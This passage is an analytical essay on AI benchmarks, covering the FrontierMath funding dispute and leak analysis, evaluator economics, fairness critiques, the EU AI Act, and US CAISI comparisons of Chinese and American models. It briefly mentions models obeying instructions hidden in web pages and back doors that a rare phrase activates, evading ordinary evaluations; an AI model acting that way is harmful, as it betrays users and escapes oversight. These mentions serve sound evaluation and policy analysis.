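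Publishing all this could make contamination easier, but the paper argues that the problem is manageable and does less harm than decisions based on badly checked scores. Testers could publish only which models got each numbered question right. Readers could then calculate whether a 2-point lead was luck, but they couldn't check whether the answer key was correct. Or testers could keep everything secret until they retire the test and then publish it in full, but by then a hospital may have spent a year using the top-scoring model.

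## Who pays for, builds and owns the tests

Keeping a test's questions secret works only if no competitor has them, but OpenAI had most of the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for. Mathematicians wrote the very hard problems specially for the benchmark, so that they could not already be in any model's training data. The non-profit Epoch AI built FrontierMath and uses it to test models, including some that OpenAI sells.

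### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes who funded the benchmark and who controlled it. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to both them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

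Epoch asked for that second permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but didn't get it until OpenAI was preparing to unveil its o3 model in December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then named its funder, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

OpenAI's involvement became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said that OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, though only in "a verbal agreement".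 OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access in training o3.

Epoch's fuller account corrected two points in this first explanation. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch had failed to tell many of them. Besiroglu had also mentioned a set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, that would let Epoch verify results independently, but Epoch was still finalising that set of 50, and OpenAI was going to receive the questions without the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test.

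When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. This matched a lower figure that OpenAI had also published in December, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. OpenAI's research chief had said at the launch that the 25% took "aggressive test-time compute settings", as *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* reports. Epoch's test gave buyers a better idea of what they would get, though it neither confirmed nor refuted the 25%.

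In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, announced a new policy. Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, tell contributors who was paying and name the funders when each benchmark was released. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". The existing contract stayed in force, though, and OpenAI continued to use FrontierMath in its publicity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* presents a score of 40.3% on the benchmark as a new state of the art.

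### Looking for signs of a leak

By 2026 Epoch could test whether OpenAI's access had helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains who had what. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the benchmark's main part, called Tiers 1–3, but lacked the solutions to 53 of them. In Tier 4, a set of 48 even harder problems, it had 28 problems with their solutions and had neither for the other 20. A model that had learned from leaked solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same comparison for an earlier model:

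| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems it had seen. Epoch says that gap is not statistically significant, but the smaller group had only 53 problems, so the margin of error is about 15 points. The result is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage, so it can't rule out that access helped.

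One group of problems may also have been easier. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the two groups for models from companies that never had access. If those models show the same gap, it comes from a difference in difficulty. If only OpenAI's models show it, the gap would be hard to explain unless OpenAI had benefited from its access.

Errors in the problems, unrelated to leaks, were a more serious fault in FrontierMath. An audit found them in 42% of the problems, and Epoch released a second version in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5 first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic was now leading on a test that its rival OpenAI had paid for, so any advantage OpenAI got from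 its access was not decisive.

OpenAI's ownership may have made the errors harder to find, because outside mathematicians could not look through the private problems unless OpenAI agreed.

### What a conflict of interest proves

Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that the deal between OpenAI and Epoch "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a result, but it doesn't show that the result is false.

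Suppose the company that makes model A paid for the medical test and now announces a high score. A hospital manager had thought A equally likely to be good or bad. An independent tester would report a high score 90% of the time if A were good and 5% of the time if it were bad. A high score from that tester would raise the manager's confidence that A is good to about 95%. The company has more ways to get the score it wants, so it might announce a high score 95% of the time if A were good and 30% of the time if it were bad. Its announcement should then raise the manager's confidence to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%.

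These numbers are invented, but they show that the conflict of interest makes the announcement weaker evidence for the model, not evidence against it. The announcement would count against the model only if companies announced high scores more often for bad models than for good ones. The manager also gains more from checking the company's claim than the independent tester's, and after a good check, the company's motives matter much less.

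But a check finds only what it looks for, and withheld solutions can reveal only one kind of influence. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe another. They write the weight of question *j* in a test as

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λℓ*a*ⱼ

Here ωⱼ⁰ is the weight the question would have had without interference, ℓ is the effort a company puts into influencing the test, λ is how easily the test's makers give way, and *a*ⱼ indicates whether the question favours the company's model. The more a good score is worth and the larger λ is, the more the company gains from this effort. They suggest that, in practice, a company is more likely to influence which questions are included than to change their weights afterwards.

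On the medical test, A led B by 5 − 30*w* points, where *w* was the share of the total that came from emergency questions. A developer who paid for the test could keep A ahead by asking for enough routine questions, without seeing answers in advance or changing any marks, so an auditor looking for leaks would find none. Readers need separate results for routine and emergency care, and an account of who chose the mix, to detect this influence.

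The same applies when a company builds the test itself. In October 2026 Cognition, which sells coding agents, published its own coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition's interest is obvious because its name is on the test, whereas OpenAI's interest in FrontierMath was not obvious when Epoch first announced that benchmark. Cognition probably also knows which programming tasks matter to customers. Readers still need to know how it chose the tasks and whether they favor its own product.

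### How an evaluator earns its living

OpenAI is one of several AI companies that pay Epoch AI for work. Epoch's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000 and most of its larger contracts. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Its total is about 96% of the listed donations that have a dollar figure. Epoch names its clients but not what they paid, so outsiders can't work out how much of its income comes from AI companies.

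Some of these contracts involve testing the clients' own products. Google DeepMind hired Epoch in 2026 to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, and xAI had Epoch evaluate models in 2025. OpenAI's contracts for 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch has also worked for investment firms, the British government and the European Union's AI Office. It keeps part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

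Epoch says that when it considers a partner, it asks whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will have "full editorial independence" over anything it can publish. It also promises to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data, which addresses the main failure of 2024. These rules are sensible, but Epoch sets them itself, and it may not require editorial independence in every contract, because the rule is only a question it asks about each project.

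Epoch's mix of clients offers some protection against bias, because a tester that favoured OpenAI would soon lose Google's trust. It wouldn't protect against a bias that all the companies share, such as a preference for tests that make AI progress look fast. Donations make Epoch less dependent on the companies, but an organisation that gets nearly all of them from one donor depends heavily on that donor's view of what is worth measuring.

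Even a tester that takes no company money depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Epoch could test GPT-5.4 before its release only because OpenAI let it. In 2025 Sevilla was wary of such work because confidentiality agreements might have stopped Epoch from sharing what it learned. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's results can also give early access to its next model to someone else.

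### A few makers and many users

Tests were coming from a small number of organisations well before FrontierMath. Bernard Koch, who later co-wrote the study of AI's monoculture, worked with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster to analyse tens of thousands of papers in about 130 areas of machine learning. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), he says that about 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. Research had also become more concentrated on a few datasets since 2015.

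Koch gives several reasons. Good datasets can cost millions of dollars, and few organisations have large amounts of certain kinds of data, such as data from self-driving cars. Researchers also tend to stay with datasets reviewers already know. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* adds that work on datasets has less prestige in machine learning than building models, so researchers have little reason to make better datasets.

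Koch says this concentration lets elite institutions subtly influence which questions researchers ask. But he stresses that his team measured the concentration and not its effects, so the study doesn't show that it harmed anyone's research. The study is also several years old. Developers cited 231 benchmarks in their 2025 announcements, which suggests that tests are no longer scarce, though they could still come from a small number of makers.

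### The benchmark ceiling

The tests may be concentrating for another reason, because questions hard enough to challenge the best models need authors who are rare and expensive. This is Esposito and Zhang's main argument. They write a model's score as

*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, such as the effect of contamination, and ε is random error. *B* is what they call the benchmark's validity. If *B* falls by half, the random error in the score doubles. They add up *B* over the questions:

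*B* = Σ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − *c*)(1 − *z*ⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the difficulty of question *j*, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and *z*ⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how well developers or models already know the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. A question can't distinguish between the leading models if they all get it right or all get it wrong.

As models improve, *c* rises and more questions become too easy, so the makers have to write harder ones to keep *B* up. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because its author has to know the field deeply, understand how AI systems fail and establish the right answer where experts disagree. They write that ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred such people. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) similarly complains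 that developers have a clear, if expensive, method for raising scores, but nobody has an equally clear method for making meaningful tests of the best models.

The market then spends too little on tests, according to Esposito and Zhang, because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay. Suppose better checking of the medical test would cost $200,000 and save hospitals $1 million in bad purchases. If the test's maker can collect only a tenth of that saving, through fees or reputation, it would spend $200,000 to get back $100,000. It therefore won't do the checking, even though the maker and the hospitals together would be $800,000 better off. Esposito and Zhang call the maker's share of the benefit α, and in this example the maker profits from checking only if α is above 0.2.

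They support the claim of scarcity with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest.

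These data are reasonable evidence that hard evaluation work needs people who are in short supply. They come from a company that sells such people's services and benefits if they seem scarce, so it would be good to have other data, though that isn't a reason to reject these. The tasks also include training work, so the premium isn't specific to benchmark questions.

The pay data don't show that the market underfunds tests. High wages mean that someone is paying for the work, and OpenAI did pay for 300 problems. In the model, underfunding follows from the assumption that α is below 1, but Esposito and Zhang list its actual value as an open question. For a company that also gains publicity from the test, α might be quite high, though the company would then be paying for a test that suits it. The argument is more convincing for independent tests, which seem more likely to be underfunded.

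The model's use of the word "validity" is also a problem, because *B* rises when questions separate the leading AI models, whatever the questions are about. A high *B* is therefore not evidence of construct validity. The hospital also still needs to know whether model A can handle an ordinary stroke, even if every leading model can. An easy question that tests this remains useful to the hospital long after it has stopped changing the ranking.

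The hardest tests don't always need experts to write the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, chosen from 652 on a list of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a computer can check the result and there is no answer key to leak. The best of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, or 3%. Each system could spend up to $300 per problem, so a full run costs at most $20,400.

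This saves the cost of writing solutions, but an expert still had to choose problems worth solving, and someone had to translate them into Lean. It also works only where a computer can check the answer. Even in mathematics, First Proof, another research-level test, used mathematicians to grade the results formally, Nature reported. No program can verify a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion the way Lean verifies a proof, so the shortage of experts would be harder to avoid in those fields.

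Esposito and Zhang want public money for independent testing institutes that keep their current questions private and reveal everything else, including who governs the test, who wrote the questions and how the institute checks for leaks. In their model, publishing current questions only reduces validity, which leaves out the benefit of letting outsiders find mistakes. Errors in 42% of a private benchmark are a good reason to account for that benefit. The institutes might catch such mistakes privately by paying a second group of experts to check the questions before anybody uses them.

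### Is benchmarking unjust?

Branford and Kraft make a moral argument against the same system. They use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, which covers social processes that hold groups of people back even when nobody intends it. Young described five "faces" of oppression. Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking and set aside the fifth, violence:

| Face of oppression | How Branford and Kraft apply it |
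|---|---|
| Exploitation | Many people's work on public tests mostly benefits the rich companies that can turn a high score into sales and influence |
| Marginalisation | Laboratories without enough computing, and researchers on less studied languages, get little recognition |
| Powerlessness | Researchers compete under rules they can't change, and users have to take the scores on trust |
| Cultural imperialism | Tests made from one culture's point of view pass for a neutral standard |

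Branford and Kraft don't accuse everyone involved in benchmarking of acting badly. Following the political theorist McKeown, they distinguish three kinds of structural injustice. Pure injustice arises from many people's acceptable choices. Avoidable injustice persists because powerful agents could change it but don't, such as homelessness in rich states that could end it. Deliberate injustice persists because powerful agents maintain it for their own gain. Branford and Kraft consider benchmarking an avoidable injustice, because its harms are now well known and the large companies could do something about them.

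The argument is most convincing about the workers who label data for low and unstable pay. Esposito and Zhang's figures support this more than they first seem to, because professionals doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. But developers also use such workers to prepare much larger quantities of training data, so fairer benchmarks alone would do little for these workers.

The argument is weaker for academic researchers. Young contrasted the powerless with professionals, who have authority and respect, and Branford and Kraft accept that by her definition researchers shouldn't count as powerless. They extend the category to researchers because those who reject the benchmarks may damage their careers. That pressure is real, but most professions have standards that a newcomer can't change, so calling the benchmarks oppressive requires showing how they differ from those standards.

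### Do benchmarks keep small laboratories out?

One objection is that some research is expensive. An astronomer at a small university can't build a giant telescope, but the cost alone doesn't mean anyone has wronged her. It would be unfair, though, if an observatory gave all its observing time to friends of the director. Similarly, a small laboratory can't complain just because it can't afford to train a large model, but it could fairly complain that one company saw a test's problems when no other could, as happened with FrontierMath.

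Branford and Kraft call the objection "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They argue that research looks expensive because the field counts only top scores as progress, and top scores take enormous amounts of computing. If the field valued other kinds of work, more of the research it valued would be cheap.

Without benchmarks, training the largest models would cost just as much, and companies would still build them because customers pay for capable products. Small laboratories, though, would lose a cheap way to prove that an idea works, which the university team behind AlexNet used. So competition on benchmarks doesn't by itself shut out people with small budgets. Their exclusion, like the monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe, seems to start when more spending reliably buys a higher score.

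Even then, the way a leaderboard ranks systems can make the exclusion worse. Suppose a university trains a model for $1 million and scores 80%, while a company spends $100 million and scores 84%. A ranking by score alone puts the company first. A ranking of what laboratories achieved with $1 million might put the university first, and would be more useful to other researchers deciding whose method to copy. High computing costs don't prevent a leaderboard from publishing both. FrontierMath Erdős already gives every system the same budget for solving each problem, though it doesn't limit what developers spend on training.

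Languages are Branford and Kraft's best example, because cost explains less of the neglect there. A team that greatly improves a system for a language with few digital texts will get little attention if prominent benchmarks test only English. Developers then have less reason to collect data in that language, and the next generation of models may serve its speakers no better. Some of this would happen anyway, since companies put more effort into languages with more paying customers. But customer demand doesn't force a university department to promote people for English-language scores.

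Whether these harms are avoidable also depends on who could prevent them. No single company can make computing cheap, and one that ignored popular benchmarks might lose customers to its rivals. Ending exclusive access is easier because it needs only a different contract. Within five months of the FrontierMath complaints, Epoch promised equal access to its later benchmarks. Leaderboard operators could publish costs next to scores, and large developers could report results in more languages while keeping their existing tests. Branford and Kraft want to go further and let affected communities help run evaluations, but these smaller changes would remove some of the unfairness the two describe.

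## How test results gain authority in law and politics

Governments could force changes that developers won't make voluntarily, but officials often get their evidence from the same kinds of test. Suppose a health ministry wants only safe models to advise patients. Officials can't observe safety directly, so they use the medical test of 1,000 questions as a proxy and set the pass mark at 83%. Model A scores 84% and gets a licence, while model B scores 82% and doesn't. Hospitals, insurers and judges may then rely on the licence without looking at the test.

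A pass mark makes small differences in scores matter a great deal. Model A's 2-point lead over model B may be luck, and a model whose true score was exactly 83% would pass only about half the time. Model B did better on emergencies, so a ministry that cared most about those has licensed the wrong model. None of this is visible from the licence, nor is the fact that officials decided that these questions represented safety and that 83% was good enough.

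### Tests without an agreed standard

Governments have long used technical standards to regulate products. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that people now give AI tests the authority of standards, although the tests haven't earned it. Following NIST, they define a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which subject experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has strict voting rules, requires a balance of interested groups and has policies for dealing with opposing views. Most standards are voluntary, so they work only if companies and the public trust how the experts reached agreement.

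In other industries, a test usually checks a product against a standard that already exists. For example, engineers, doctors and manufacturers can first agree how hard a blow a bicycle helmet should absorb, and a laboratory then tests helmets by dropping them onto an anvil. In AI, a company or research group usually publishes a test first, and policymakers then treat a good score as if it met a standard, even though nobody has had to agree on how much safety the public should get.

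Abdu and Jacobs worry that this moves authority from regulators and subject experts to the companies that build AI. OpenAI, for instance, presents its work on child safety, bias and elections as evidence that it leads in safety. If people accept a company's tests as standards, they may also accept its engineers as authorities on protecting children, and specialists in that field lose influence. New tests also appear constantly, and there is no agreement on which test to use for which purpose, so a company can pick the ones that suit it.

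Abdu and Jacobs's evidence is mostly the language that companies and officials use. They don't trace a particular decision to show that a regulator deferred to a company's score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told US senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed money. Abdu and Jacobs treat this testimony, one of their main examples, as an argument for delaying regulation, but Amodei said the money would help make "a testing and auditing regime" effective, which sounds more like preparing for regulation.

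Formal standards have some of the same faults as benchmarks. From around the 1980s, small groups of companies wrote standards faster by leaving other interests out. Abdu and Jacobs accept this and don't think making benchmarks more like standards would fix their faults. They want people to agree on standards before anyone builds the tests, and want subject experts and the people affected to help define the terms.

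### How tests help to create abilities

Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, argues that testing helps create the abilities it reports. It does this partly by shaping what people believe. When Google launched Gemini Ultra in 2023, it listed the model's capabilities under headings such as "general", "reasoning" and "math". The "general" capability was the score on MMLU, where Gemini got 90% and ChatGPT 86.4%. Investors and officials who take that heading literally will plan for a machine with general ability. Such impressions can greatly affect a company's value. Google lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after its Bard chatbot made a mistake in a product demonstration.

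Testing also changes the models. Researchers write new tests, and developers can use the questions as training data. Poorly paid contractors rate answers, and users report failures for free. The next model then does better, so announcing an ability can help bring it about. Grill calls this network of datasets, leaderboards, raters and users a testing infrastructure. It is political because the companies selling the products largely control it. They decide which outsiders get access and which complaints to act on, and a failure that affects a small minority of users may hardly show up in their data.

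AI abilities can still be real. A proof that passes a computer check is correct whatever anyone calls the ability behind it. Grill's point applies best to the names of abilities, which matter a great deal once a law or contract uses them. He suggests replacing "emotion recognition" with "expression classification", because the answer key records how people interpreted staged pictures. He also suggests replacing "accuracy" with "test agreement". An official who reads that a system agrees with 90% of the labels has a reason to ask who wrote them.

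### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics used in the system's instructions. The article sets no minimum score, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as measurement institutes.

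Providers have a lot of freedom in choosing metrics. Suppose a hiring system judges 95% of 900 applicants correctly but only 65% of another 100, who trained abroad. Its overall accuracy is 92%, and the provider can truthfully report that number. A buyer needs the separate figures to see that the system misjudges about a third of the applicants who trained abroad.

Lawmakers at least set the duty before the tests, which is closer to the order Abdu and Jacobs want. European standards bodies must fill in the details, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. But the standards came late. Article 15 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for systems like these, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

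The Act treats general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, differently. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models'. The Commission can judge this with benchmarks, among other tools, but the law presumes it whenever training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for a language model is

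operations ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training text. With *N* at 100 billion and *D* at 15 trillion, the result is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. Training on 2 trillion more fragments would take the model over it.

This rule does well on procedural objectivity, because two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same answer. But it measures training compute, and a model trained with less compute could be more dangerous than one trained with more. The Act therefore allows exceptions. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold after considering benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria. Benchmarks matter most in these disputed cases, where companies have the most reason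 to contest the results.

Once a model is in the group, its provider has to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, so the company that sells the model produces much of the evidence about it. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

### American policy and a change of purpose

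The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its main federal testing office works through voluntary agreements with developers. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, with a mission to identify, measure and mitigate the risks of advanced AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, re-founded it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which his department called "pro-innovation, pro-science". It has since changed its name again, amid a White House campaign to call AI "super intelligence", described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026).

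Evaluation remained the office's main work under every name, but its purpose changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's current duties. The office tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compares American systems with those of adversaries. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. An office that promotes one side's products has a conflict of interest when it compares them with the other side's, so its results need careful checking.

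Test results can also determine what the government buys. NIST reports that CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as keeping out models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

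No test can measure neutrality until somebody defines it, and the obvious definitions can conflict with truthfulness. Imagine a test with 50 factual claims popular with one party, 30 of them true, and 50 popular with the other, 20 of them true. A model that accepts all the true claims and no others will look biased because it accepts more of the first party's claims. A model that accepts equal numbers from each party must get at least ten claims wrong. An agency could call either model neutral, depending on the definition it uses.

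The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of dogma, so it isn't neutral about what counts as bias. Its supporters can fairly reply that developers had already made political choices in training their models, and that leaving them alone would also favour somebody. Abdu and Jacobs cite the order as one of several events that exposed the politics in evaluation.

A June 2026 order on the most advanced models gives one test a more direct role. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), it creates a voluntary scheme with classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), and a period for government review before release. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Secrecy makes it hard for developers to train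 for the test, but it also means that an American developer has to ask the NSA whether its model qualifies, whereas a European one can calculate whether its model crosses 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders also can't check that the agency treats rival companies alike.

### Measuring the gap with China

In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results made it look about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, American models released two months earlier.

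CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. Averaging the scores within each field gives these results:

| Field | Number of tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | 2 | 79.5% | 69.5% | 59% |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.3% |

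To get from scores to months, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4's ability was close to GPT-5's, which was about eight months old.

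This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. V4 was slightly better than Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but much worse in the other three fields, which no single number can show. The size of the gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave every field equal weight, so the single cybersecurity test counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. V4 is 7.7 points behind Opus 4.6 in a simple average of the five fields, but 4.8 points behind in a simple average of the nine tests. Opus leads either way, but an official could justify describing V4 as "slightly behind" or "well behind".

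CAISI's result is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, used the same agent software and limits for all the models, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running V4 properly. It also included two tests that models were unlikely to have seen. V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points behind on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could the different skills the two tests require.

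Two of the tests also came from organizations with an interest in the results. OpenAI developed FrontierScience, one of the two science tests, and its own models were part of the comparison. Abdu and Jacobs worry about this kind of company influence, though V4 beat Opus 4.6 on that test by 2 points. The abstract reasoning test came from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that had urged the White House to set up a federal benchmarking hub and support independent evaluators. The ARC Prize Foundation (2025) welcomed the government's adoption of its proposals and described benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". It warned that benchmarks led by China could put American companies at a disadvantage. The foundation could still build a fair test, but a Chinese developer would have reason to want someone else to check it.

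The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 roughly three to six months behind the best models, a more modest claim than CAISI's comparison suggests. The actual disagreement may therefore be between CAISI's estimate of eight months and one of about five.

By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, had reported a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. This percentage can't be compared directly with a gap measured in months, and scores near the maximum make any gap look small. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 99% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and V4 scored 96%, a gap of only 3 points, but V4 made four times as many errors.

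### What politicians did with the results

The centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, shows how officials can cite a result without its caveats. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the company's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Adoption depends on marketing and trust as well as quality, so it is an odd item in a technical comparison. Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* records CAISI's warning that its measurements had known limitations and that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

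In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford objects to NIST's entire evaluation. He points out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data, and accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He presents his view of the motives behind the report as opinion. The lack of such evidence limits what people can conclude from the report, but a model can be insecure without containing anything malicious. For example, it may obey harmful instructions hidden in a web page.

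Later evaluations are harder to dismiss as propaganda because they include results that favor the Chinese companies. CAISI found that V4 cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A report written only to alarm American users would probably have left out the finding about the other languages.

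The American centre worked with the UK AI Security Institute to assess Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. On another test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in an average of 20.

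The two institutes acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rested on one benchmark. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with each model. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks. These tests did not cover whether the American safeguards would have succeeded, though a reader could easily conclude that they would have.

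Politicians can use the same evidence to argue that Chinese models are weak or that they are a threat. In 2025 Lutnick emphasised that DeepSeek lagged. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models were spreading through the American economy partly because of their "near-frontier performance". Both claims can be true, since a model eight months behind may be good enough for most customers. The committee also warned that the models could behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. This warning is reasonable, because no sample of tests can rule out a back door that only a rare phrase activates. But if officials count bad results against Chinese models and never count good ones in their favour, the tests aren't informing the decision.

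### The case for common evidence

Officials will decide which models to buy, restrict or license even if they lack good tests. Without measurements, they would have to rely on companies' promises, their own impressions or a developer's nationality. Those decisions would be just as political and harder to challenge. Hartford could dispute the 2025 report because CAISI had published its findings. He would have had much less evidence to examine if Lutnick had announced that DeepSeek was dangerous without publishing any.

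Porter's account of the Army Corps of Engineers supports this defence, because the Corps's figures gave the railways and electricity companies something specific to attack. In a letter citing the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Senator Budd (2026) argues that the capacity to evaluate AI will become "more critical" as more industries adopt the technology. Even Abdu and Jacobs write that "governance by evaluation is not the problem"; they object to people hiding the political choices it involves.

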